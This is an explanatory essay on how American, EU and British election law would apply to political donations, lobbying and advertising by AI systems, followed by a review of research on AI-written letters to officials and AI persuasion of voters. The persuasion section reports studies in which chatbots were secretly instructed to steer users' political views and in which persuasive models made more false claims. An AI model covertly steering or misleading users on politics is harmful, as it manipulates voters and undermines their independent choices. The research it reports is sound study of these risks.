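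That criticism is fair if supporters offer the ban as a way to limit the industry's influence. It is weaker against the argument from entrenchment, which depends on acting before AI systems have money to give. Congress banned company contributions only after companies had become large donors, and legislators have struggled ever since to control the money given in other ways. A legislature could pass both kinds of rule, but it would need separate reasons for each, and a ban on AI systems would be much easier to pass because no existing donor would lose by it.

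## What do the rules on foreign political spending show?

Foreign nationals may not give money to American candidates or buy advertisements urging people to vote for or against them. Companies may not give money to candidates either, but *Citizens United* allowed them to buy such advertisements. The ban on foreign money is the closest model in American law for a ban on political activity by AI systems, because it keeps a whole class of actors from both giving and spending. It also forbids foreigners to take part in other people's decisions about political money. Applying that part to AI systems would outlaw much of what campaigns do every day.

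### The ban on foreign money

*Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2011), the leading case on the ban, describes how Congress expanded it. In 1966 Congress barred agents of foreign governments and companies from contributing to candidates, and in 1974 it extended the ban to foreign citizens other than permanent residents. Foreigners could still give to parties. A Senate committee found that some had used such gifts around the 1996 elections to buy access to American officials, and that the Chinese government had tried to influence policy by financing campaigns. In 2002 Congress also banned foreigners from giving to parties and from spending independently on elections.

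The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, applies to federal, state and local elections. It also bans anyone from soliciting or accepting the money. "Foreign nationals" include foreign governments, companies formed or based abroad, and people who are neither American nationals nor permanent residents. An AI system is none of these, wherever its servers are. But if a company in Shanghai used an AI agent to buy advertisements against a senator, the company would break the law.

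Quill, the AI-run company, might already count as foreign in some circumstances. A company registered in the United States counts as foreign unless its principal place of business is also there. In other areas of law, American courts take this to be the place from which a company's officers direct it. Quill has no officers, so if its model ran in a data centre in Iceland, the FEC could argue that Quill's principal place of business was there.

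### Who belongs to the political community?

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian working at a New York law firm, wanted to give money to three candidates and hand out flyers for Barack Obama in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to Republicans. Both lived in the United States on temporary work visas and argued that the First Amendment protected their plans. A federal court in Washington ruled against them in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice.

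Kavanaugh started from older cases in which the Supreme Court had let governments bar foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers, because those activities are part of how a people governs itself. He reasoned that paying for an election campaign is at least as close to self-government as teaching in a school. The government therefore had a compelling interest in keeping foreign citizens from paying for campaigns. He concluded that the ban would survive even strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to restrictions on speech.

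Bluman and Steiman objected that children and companies may spend money on elections even though they cannot vote either. Kavanaugh answered that children and American companies, unlike foreign citizens, belong to the American political community.

This reasoning would help justify a ban on political activity by AI systems. Kavanaugh relied on the interest in preventing foreign influence, whereas the majority in *Citizens United* relied on corruption. That interest applies to advertisements as much as to contributions. If a court accepted that AI systems are also outside the political community, Congress could ban both kinds of spending without showing that either was corrupt.

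An AI system would be easy to exclude from the community, since it is not a citizen of any country and cannot vote. Even Quill might be outside it, because Kavanaugh contrasted foreigners with American citizens and "entities made up of such citizens", and Quill is not made up of citizens.

But the older cases are all about foreign citizens, where Kavanaugh stressed that the government's power is greatest, and courts have no comparable line of cases about software. Kavanaugh also explained why Congress could treat temporary visitors differently from permanent residents, who have a long-term stake in the country and can serve in its armed forces. Temporary visitors, he wrote, owe their main loyalty to another country. An AI system trained in California isn't tied to another country, and a court might see it as a product of the American community. The argument also doesn't apply to delegated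 choices. The Ohio user belongs to the political community, and *Bluman* gives no reason to stop her from choosing a candidate with help from software.

The *Bluman* precedent may not be secure. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion, and such an affirmance settles only the precise questions in the case. *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that *Bluman* rests on cases from a more xenophobic age and conflicts with the Court's reasoning in *Citizens United* about treating speakers differently. A ban on AI systems would not be xenophobic, but it would lose its best model if the Court abandoned those older cases.

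Kavanaugh also left open whether Congress could extend the ban to permanent residents. He read the statute as allowing foreigners to speak and spend money on political issues, and said his ruling should not be read to support a ban on such speech and spending, or on lobbying by foreigners in the country. So *Bluman* supports a ban on contributions and election advertising by AI systems, but anyone who wants to ban them from lobbying would need another argument.

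### Taking part in a decision

A foreign national who could not donate money could still tell an American company where to donate its own. The FEC's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, therefore provides that a foreign national may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" anyone's decisions about election spending or about running a political committee.

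Suppose a German engineering group owns a pump maker in Ohio. The pump maker is an American company because it is registered and headquartered there, and it may give to a super PAC from its own American earnings. But only citizens and permanent residents may take part in the decision. If the group's chief executive emails from Stuttgart to suggest supporting a particular senator, he breaks the rule, even though no German money is involved. Companies in this position usually leave such decisions to a committee of American employees.

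Barry Zekelman's case shows how strictly the FEC applies this rule. Zekelman, a Canadian, ran Zekelman Industries, a Chicago steel-tube maker. In 2018 its subsidiary Wheatland Tube gave $1.75 million to America First Action, a super PAC that supported President Trump. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in 2019. According to Political Law Briefing, none of the money appeared to come from abroad, and the only violation was Zekelman's part in the decision. The FEC rejected the defence that an American had the final say, because a foreigner may not take part in the decision at all.

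The settlement came in April 2022, about four years after the first payment. The $975,000 penalty was large by the FEC's standards but only 56% of the gift, and the super PAC had been able to use the money in two elections.

### What if the rule named AI systems?

If "AI system" replaced "foreign national" in the regulation, human approval would no longer be a defence. Even if the Ohio user read her agent's reasons for choosing a candidate, thought about them for a day and confirmed the $50 payment with her fingerprint, the agent would still have taken part in her decision.

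The table applies the reworded rule to ordinary practices.

| Practice | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A committee asks a model which towns to advertise in | Illegal, even if the manager changes half the list |
| A committee buys online advertisements and lets the platform's software choose who sees them | Probably illegal, because the software decides where the money goes |
| A company officer asks a chatbot to compare two senators' records before the company gives to a super PAC | Probably illegal, as indirect participation |
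| A committee uses a model to rank past donors by how likely they are to give again | Illegal if this counts as running the committee |
| A staff member asks a chatbot to shorten an advertisement | Probably legal, because the committee has already decided to run it |
| Hodges tells ChatGPT's agent to give $50 to Sherrod Brown | Legal, because he has already chosen the candidate and the amount |

Online advertising would cause the most trouble. On the large platforms, machine-learning software decides which user sees which advertisement, so almost every campaign that advertises online would be breaking the law. The authorities would have to choose which ones to pursue, and the rule would lose the main advantage of a bright line, because people couldn't tell from its text what would get them into trouble.

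FEC guidance, which the Silicon Valley Chinese Association Foundation reposted in *Foreign Nationals*, lets foreign volunteers design campaign materials, give speeches and ask for donations as long as they stay out of decisions. This distinction is sensible for volunteers, who can leave before a decision is made. It is harder to apply to a model that drafts three versions of an advertisement, predicts which will win the most votes and recommends a budget for it, all in one answer.

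The present rule might already apply to some AI systems. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek is legally a foreign national. If DeepSeek had trained a model to favour certain candidates, and an American committee let that model choose its advertising, DeepSeek would arguably be taking part in the decision indirectly. Without evidence of such training, the committee seems only to be using foreign software. The FEC would have to find out how DeepSeek trained the model, which the committee is unlikely to know.

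### Who would pay the penalty?

The participation rule penalizes the foreigner, but an AI system has no legal capacity to pay a fine, so a similar rule for AI systems would depend on provisions that penalize other people. The FEC explains that it is illegal to knowingly give a foreign national substantial help in making a banned contribution, and the regulation extends this to independent spending. For AI systems, a ban like this could cover someone who sets up an agent's wallet so that it can donate, or a consultant who places the agent's advertisements. A card company that processes millions of payments would normally not be liable, because it would not know about the donation.

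Under the regulation, a campaign treasurer counts as knowing that money is foreign if the facts would make a reasonable person ask and the treasurer doesn't. The Code of Federal Regulations lists four warning signs: a foreign passport, a foreign address, a foreign bank and residence abroad. Getting a copy of the donor's valid American passport satisfies the duty to ask, unless the treasurer actually knows that the money is foreign.

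This part of the rule would adapt fairly well to AI. Lawmakers could list signs of an AI donor, such as the word "Automated" in a company's name or a hundred donations from different people in the same second. The passport is harder to replace, because the Ohio user could send a copy of hers, which would prove that she is a citizen but not that she chose the candidate.

### Ballot measures and issue advertising

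The FEC has held that the federal ban does not apply to ballot measures, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Ohio Ban on Political Contributions by Green Card Holders*. A good deal of foreign-owned money has gone into ballot measure campaigns. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics* (2025) describes a long fight over a transmission line that would carry Canadian electricity through Maine. H.Q. Energy Services, an American company owned by Québec's public utility, contributed about $22 million to political committees in the state between 2013 and 2023. An AI system barred only from candidate elections could still spend money on ballot measures, and a referendum on AI regulation might matter more to it than who holds a seat in Congress.

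Ohio closed this gap in 2024. Its law bans foreign nationals from spending on ballot measures as well as contributing to state candidates, as Thapar explains in *OPAWL*, an appeals court opinion from that year. Unlike the federal ban, the law also covers permanent residents. A trial judge blocked the law on their behalf, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that order in *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership v. Yost* (2025). Two months later, both sides agreed to end the case without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Challenge to Ohio’s Ban on Foreign Campaign Donations Is Dropped* (2025). If the Ohio user were a permanent resident, her $50 would be illegal in a state race but legal in a race for Congress.

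Issue advertising is a larger gap. Kavanaugh read the federal ban on independent spending as covering only advertisements whose sole reasonable interpretation is an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Under that reading, an advertisement that said "Senator Smith wants to switch off your AI assistant. Call her and complain" could run the week before an election. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* reports that lawyers for Concord, a Russian company that prosecutors accused of funding fake American accounts on social media, used this reading in its defence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Concord in 2020, before a trial.

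States have trouble closing this gap even with disclosure rules. In November 2026, 81% of Michigan voters approved Proposal 2, which would require groups, foreign or domestic, that mention candidates in issue advertisements to register and disclose their finances. According to The Manchester Mirror's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026), Judge Paul Maloney suspended this part of the law in early December for 28 days. It seemed to him to cover anyone who discussed political issues at any time. He may still uphold the rule, but a law requiring disclosure from every issue advertiser in order to find the AI systems among them would face the same objection.

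### Companies with some foreign owners

An American company can have many foreign shareholders without becoming a foreign national. Several states have tried to change this by setting a limit on foreign ownership.

Minnesota had the strictest limit, a 2023 law that barred a company from election spending if one foreign investor held 1% of it or several together held 5%, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Foreign Corporate Election Spending Ban in Minnesota*. A federal judge permanently blocked the restriction in February 2025 in *Minnesota Chamber of Commerce v. Choi* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota). The judge found no earlier case in which an American company had ceased to be American because of its foreign shareholders, however many it had. The state also had to pay the Chamber's lawyers $706,856, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Commerce Group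 Gets Fees in Political Contribution Row*.

Maine's voters approved a narrower law in 2023, with 86% in favour. It covered companies in which a foreign government held at least 5%, directly or through a company it owned, and companies whose election decisions a foreign government took part in. Central Maine Power, the state's largest electricity company, met the 5% test because Qatar's sovereign wealth fund indirectly owned between 7% and 11% of it. The company and its affiliates had contributed nearly $73 million over a decade, some of it to fight a proposal to take over its assets.

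The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit kept the law on hold in July 2025. Maine had no evidence that Qatar had tried to influence the company's political spending, and the company had obvious reasons of its own to spend. The court also pointed out that foreign ownership of a listed company can change within a day, so a company near the limit might stay silent to be safe. In autumn 2026 the trial judge partly granted the companies' request, permanently blocking important parts of the law, according to *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s Decision* (Erikson, 2026).

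A legislature could not easily adapt the 5% test to AI systems. Share registers record who owns a company, but no register shows what proportion of its decisions came from a model. That proportion would also change whenever an employee tried a new AI product.

Maine's participation test is more useful. Maine took its wording almost directly from the federal regulation, and the judges thought it fitted the state's purpose better than the 5% test because it was based on conduct. They still found it likely to be too broad, partly because it covered American companies that the federal definition leaves out, and partly because Maine had done little to defend it except point to the federal rule.

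Judge Seth Aframe, who agreed with the result, went further in a separate opinion. He thought that a state may stop foreigners from taking part in American elections, but may not silence an American company because a foreign government influenced what it said. In his view, unless the foreign government controls the company, the company makes its own decision, and the First Amendment protects it. This is hard to reconcile with the FEC's treatment of Zekelman, where it made no difference that an American had the final say. If other judges adopt Aframe's view, an American company that takes a model's advice and then decides for itself would have a strong claim to protection. Quill's claim would be weaker, because the model alone makes its decisions.

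The states have drawn different conclusions from these defeats. Steptoe's *Steps to Take as States Expand Foreign Influence Bans* reports that Kansas, Kentucky and Indiana now require companies that contribute to political campaigns to file certifications if their foreign revenue over the past four years exceeds a threshold. The threshold is $50,000 in Indiana and $100,000 in the other two states. Revenue is easier to check than influence, but a manufacturer that sells $100,000 of pumps to Canada is not obviously under Canadian control. A similar test for AI systems might measure how much of a company's revenue came from work done by AI agents, but it would soon cover most of the software industry.

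### Registration instead of a ban

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 takes a different approach, allowing people to do political work for foreigners but requiring them to disclose it. Anyone who tries to influence American officials or the public at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department within ten days. They must report their income and activities every six months and label the material they distribute. Several groups are exempt, including many lobbyists who have registered with Congress.

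Aframe cited this Act as a contrast to Maine's law. Courts have upheld the Act because it requires people to identify themselves without stopping them from speaking. A version for AI systems could therefore cover lobbying and issue advertising, even though *Bluman* does not support a ban on either. A person who sent letters to Congress at the direction of an AI system acting on its own account would have to register, and would have to label the letters.

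A rule that used the words "direction or control" would also cover fewer people than one that used "participate". A constituent who asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter is directing the software, so she would not have to register. The Ohio user did not act at her agent's request either, since the agent sent the letter without asking her. But an agent with its own wallet and email account may not need a human to act for it, in which case the rule would leave nobody to register.

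Enforcement of the 1938 Act has been uneven and at times unfair. In 1951 the government prosecuted the historian W. E. B. Du Bois, then 83, because his peace group had not registered. The judge acquitted him for lack of evidence that the group worked for a foreign principal. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A registration law for AI systems would give officials similar discretion over political groups they disliked, especially if most of those groups used AI.

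### European advertising and British donors

The European Union combines disclosure with a short ban on most foreign sponsors before a vote. Its Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence elections, referendums or legislation. This includes the ballot measures and much of the issue advertising that the American ban does not cover. Each advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor, with a notice that states the amount paid and who ultimately controls the sponsor. In the last three months before a vote, companies may sell political advertising only to EU citizens, foreign residents who may vote in that election, and organizations established in the EU that no non-EU person or entity ultimately owns or controls.

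An AI system that buys advertisements with money from its own wallet fits none of these categories, so a publisher would have to refuse them during those three months. A version of Quill registered in Ireland might still qualify, because it would be established in the EU and nobody, foreign or not, would own or control it.

The regulation requires campaigns to disclose their own use of AI. If a sponsor targets an advertisement using personal data, the notice must say whether an AI system helped to choose who saw it. An American-style participation rule would make the same practice illegal. Even these disclosure rules led Google and Meta to stop selling political advertising in the EU in 2025. The companies considered the rules too difficult to apply, and small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters as a result.

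Britain lists who may give to political parties. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, a party may accept more than £500 only from a permissible donor, such as a person on the electoral register, a trade union, or a British-registered company that carries on business in the country. The party has 30 days to check the donor and return the money if necessary. An AI system is not on the list, so it cannot give more than £500, and nobody has to decide whether it is a "person" or belongs to a political community. American law lets everyone give unless a rule excludes them, so excluding a new kind of donor requires a new rule.

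The list does not deal with delegated choices, since a British user in the Ohio user's position would be on the electoral register. It also includes companies regardless of who owns them, which has long worried people who fear that foreigners donate through British companies. The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill in February 2026 partly to address this. As introduced, the bill would require a company to have earned enough revenue to cover its donation and make parties assess the risk that a donor is passing on someone else's money. In March, ministers also announced a moratorium on cryptocurrency donations after a review of foreign interference by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant.

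The moratorium would block the kind of money an AI system can most easily hold for itself. The revenue test would stop a shell company set up to pass on a gift, but a British version of Quill would have enough revenue to meet the test.

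## How could an AI system influence politics through people?

An AI system with no wallet, company or vote can still affect politics if people act on what it writes. It can choose the candidates they give money to, write their letters to officials, change their minds about how to vote, or advise the politicians they elect. In each case, a person performs the political act, so a ban on AI systems acting on their own behalf would not apply.

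Sometimes the user wants the AI system's influence. The Ohio user might ask her agent which candidates want to limit rents, just as she might ask a well-informed friend. The influence may instead come from a bias that the developer built in, or from one that the model learned from its training data without anyone intending it. Any of these could lead to the same $50 donation, and the campaign could not tell from the payment which had happened.

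### Money

The straw donor ban is the main American rule against making political donations through other people. The U.S. Code's *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (2014) bars anyone from giving in another person's name, lending their own name to such a gift, or knowingly accepting one. The eCFR regulation *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions* gives the example of a donor who passes on money from someone else, "the true contributor", without telling the campaign. According to the FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), the violator is sometimes a person who has reached the contribution limit and pays someone else to give more, and sometimes a company that reimburses its employees' donations. In both cases, investigators have to trace the money to its source.

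Suppose 1,000 adults use the same AI system, and it recommends the same candidate for Congress to all of them. Each user's agent then gives the candidate the 2026 legal maximum of $3,500 per election from the user's own bank account. The candidate would receive $7 million across the primary and general elections, while a single donor could have given only $7,000.

The straw donor ban would not stop any of this, because the users gave their own money in their own names and the system only chose the candidate. The ban would apply if the developer had put $3,500 into each user's account to fund the gifts, because the developer would be the true contributor.

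Human fundraisers can legally do something similar. Bundlers persuade their friends and colleagues to give the maximum, and presidents have made some of them ambassadors. But another rule may apply if a fundraiser handles the money. The regulation *Earmarked contributions*, in the eCFR, defines a conduit as a person who receives a contribution meant for a particular candidate and forwards it. If the conduit exercises "any direction or control" over the choice of candidate, the whole gift counts against the conduit's limit as well as the donor's. Someone who picked the candidate for all 1,000 donors and forwarded their money would be treated as having given $3.5 million, a thousand times the limit. FEC guidance also says that a company may not act as a conduit at all.

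Apart from the ban on foreigners taking part in decisions, this rule is the closest American campaign law comes to taking into account who chose the candidate. But it would not cover the 1,000 users' agents, because they type card details into the campaign's own web page and never receive any money. The firm that processes the cards is exempt as an ordinary payment processor. Lawmakers could extend the rule to software that chooses the recipient, but they would have to specify whose contribution limit the gifts count against, since an AI system has none.

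Even a platform that holds donors' money can avoid being a contributor. In *AO 2025-05* (2025), the FEC approved a plan by the company PM.com to pass on its subscribers' small monthly gifts to candidates and parties. The company would charge its usual price, keep the gifts in a separate account and screen out illegal ones. The precedents the FEC cited include its 2014 opinion on Crowdpac, a website that matched users with candidates who shared their views and processed the users' donations. The FEC had therefore accepted software that suggests candidates long before ChatGPT existed, at least where the user makes the final choice.

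The rule on gifts by children looks more closely at the donor's own decision. In 2002 Congress banned anyone under eighteen from giving to federal candidates or parties, because it suspected parents of using their children to get round the limits. The Supreme Court struck down the ban the next year in *McConnell v. FEC*. It held that children have a First Amendment right to contribute and found little evidence that parents were doing this. The FEC then went back to a rule much like the one it had first adopted in 1977. Under *Contributions by minors*, in the eCFR, a child may give as much as an adult if three conditions hold:

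- The child makes the decision "knowingly and voluntarily".
- The child owns or controls the money, such as wages or savings in an account in their name.
- Nobody gave the child the money in order to fund the contribution, and no other individual controls the gift in any other way.

The FEC's *Contributions and Donations by Minors* (2005) explains how the agency judges whether a child's decision to donate was knowing and voluntary. It considers the child's age, whether they are used to managing money, whether they have given to causes before, and whether the gift would put a parent over the limit if it were the parent's own. Wages from an after-school job count in the child's favour more than income from a family trust. The FEC chose a standard rather than a bright-line rule. It refused to set a minimum age, or even to presume that very young children cannot decide, because it wanted to leave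 room for exceptions.

Suppose it were applied to the 1,000 adult users, of whom 600 compared the candidates and approved the gift, 300 tapped "approve" without reading anything, and 100 found out the next morning. The $2.1 million that the 600 gave for the primary would all pass. The $350,000 from the 100 would fail, because they made no decision. The remaining $1.05 million is harder to judge. The 300 acted voluntarily, but it is doubtful whether they knew what they were doing, though people also sign cheques for causes they have barely looked into. The condition about control by another "individual" would not help, because software is not an individual.

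The test about parents would adapt better. The FEC could ask whether the developer or its executives had already given the same candidate the maximum, which would be a reason to look for deliberate steering. But the FEC considers children's gifts one case at a time, and it could not question every user of a popular agent about what they had read before approving a donation. *McConnell* also suggests that courts would want evidence that developers were using adults this way before letting Congress restrict those adults' donations.

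### Messages to officials

In January 2023 John Nay, a researcher at Stanford, tested whether a language model could do part of a lobbyist's job. For *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, he gave GPT-3.5 summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of public companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to a given company. When the model answered yes, it could also draft a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. It judged relevance correctly 75.1% of the time. That was barely useful, since always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%, but the previous version of the model scored only 52.2%. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it stopped at drafting the letter, whereas the agents on sale in 2026 can find the bill, write the letter and send it.

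In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University emailed more than 32,000 letters to about 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, abortion and schools. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the others. Kreps and Kriner (2023) reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* that the response rate for GPT-3's letters was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students' letters.

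The experiment shows that offices could not easily tell the letters apart, or did not try to. The researchers counted replies, which staff may send without changing anyone's mind, so the experiment doesn't show that any legislator voted differently. Each legislator received only four or five messages on average, so it could not show the effect of ten thousand. Legislators in 2020 had little reason to suspect a machine, but now they might discount every well-written letter, including those from real constituents.

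People can flood an agency with fake messages without using a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake. About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign that broadband companies paid for to show public support for repeal. The marketing firms they used were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up people's consent and submitted comments in their names. A college student in California used simple software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

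The companies and the student chose their own aims, and the software only filled in forms. There is no good evidence that the comments changed the outcome. The FCC's chairman had announced his plan before they arrived, and the agency carried it out. Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties, but the attorney general did not show that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

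Investigators caught many of the fake comments because the wording repeated, but a language model can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

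By 2025 campaigners could buy this as a service. That June the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in early 2026 that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. Agency staff contacted a few of the supposed authors, and at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. Those replies don't show what share of the comments were fake, and the comments may not have decided the vote, because board members had also heard many objections about the cost of new appliances.

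In each of these cases, the relevant law concerned whose name was on the message. Submitting comments under somebody else's name can be fraud, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, regardless of who or what wrote the text. It is less clear how California's new law on bots at local meetings would apply to a resident who clicks "send" on a letter that an AI system wrote for her. If she agrees with the letter, she is doing what people did for decades with printed postcards from campaign groups.

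Federal agencies have some protection against large numbers of comments. They must consider the significant points the public raises about a proposed rule, but they don't have to count comments as votes, so ten thousand versions of one argument should carry no more weight than one. Legislators are more exposed because they want to know how many constituents care. The hardest case for them would be many AI agents each deciding on their own, as the Ohio user's did, to write about the same bill. Each letter would carry a real constituent's name and come from that person's own account. No such case is known yet.

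### Persuading voters

The evidence is much better on whether AI systems can change people's political opinions. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on the issue on a 100-point scale. Some of the models had instructions to persuade participants, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

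The persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. With the most effective combination of model, instructions and training, the estimate rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. But the models that made the most factual claims also tended to make more false ones. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims don't seem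 to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive.

A developer does not need a large model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rule that applied only to the biggest AI companies would miss a campaign that used such a model.

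These experiments measured opinions about policies, but elections are mostly about candidates. A related study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change opinions of candidates. Brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, as Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters by about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the effects were closer to ten points. One would expect a smaller effect in the American race because most voters had firm opinions of both candidates. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that people's political views are extremely hard to change.

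Talking with a model can also lead people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a model about either one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, or something neutral. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, it also made people 6.1 points more likely to give some of their study earnings to the group behind the petition instead of to another charity.

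Different techniques worked best for changing opinions and for getting people to act. Supplying facts changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. Getting supporters to act would suit a political campaign, which spends much of its effort persuading its own supporters to vote and donate. Likewise, an agent talking to the 1,000 users might raise a lot of money for a candidate without changing anyone's politics. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the participants gave away small sums that they had just earned from the researchers, so the results can't show how many people would give $3,500 of their savings.

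The larger problem with all of these experiments is that the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the study.

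Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one. The margin of error for the one-point shift runs from 1.6 points in the direction opposite to the one intended to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

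The hidden persuasion failed largely because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But frequency doesn't fully explain the failure. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many of these messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

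Some users also noticed the steering and rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which such suspicion made a chatbot less persuasive. So a company that steered its chatbot would risk losing customers for a small political gain, and stronger steering would be easier to detect.

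This is the best evidence so far on influence that a developer builds into a chatbot, and it is fairly reassuring. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a developer could also change its training, which made models more persuasive in the British experiments. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. On the other hand, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few people have firm views. Voters in a presidential race would probably be harder to persuade.

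Small effects could still matter if one system reached enough people. Suppose one million people vote in a referendum, split evenly, and half of each side uses a chatbot steered to favor one side. The chatbot then reaches 250,000 people on the other side. If it persuades 1% of them, 2,500 people switch and the margin changes by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. That is half the change that the 10,000 copies would produce by voting as a bloc, and no AI system has to vote. These assumptions are generous, since fewer than half of voters may use any one company's chatbot and the one-point effect is uncertain.

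Unintended influence is harder to study because researchers can't compare a model with and without an instruction to persuade. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) found that all 18 models tested favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump in a simulated vote. In a second experiment, 935 registered American voters discussed the candidates with one of three models, none of which had been instructed to persuade. Afterwards, about a fifth of Trump's supporters backed him less strongly. The researchers arranged these conversations too, so the result shows how a model that favors one candidate might affect people who discuss an election with it, but not how many people would choose to have such a discussion.

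### How many voters ask?

Few Americans seem to have used AI much for the 2026 midterms. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October found that 8% of U.S. adults, or roughly 21 million people, were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In May, Change Research asked 1,892 people which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% named a chatbot, as caucusai reports in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Far more named news articles (68%) or conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%). The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a decline in chatbot use.

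Few people seem to ask AI whom to vote for, which is different from asking it for facts. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters who did ask for help with that choice. But in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or around 25, asked for a voting recommendation.

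These numbers could grow quickly. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). People who use an agent for everything else may start using it for their ballot too. The figures also leave out people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page and don't think of that as asking a chatbot.

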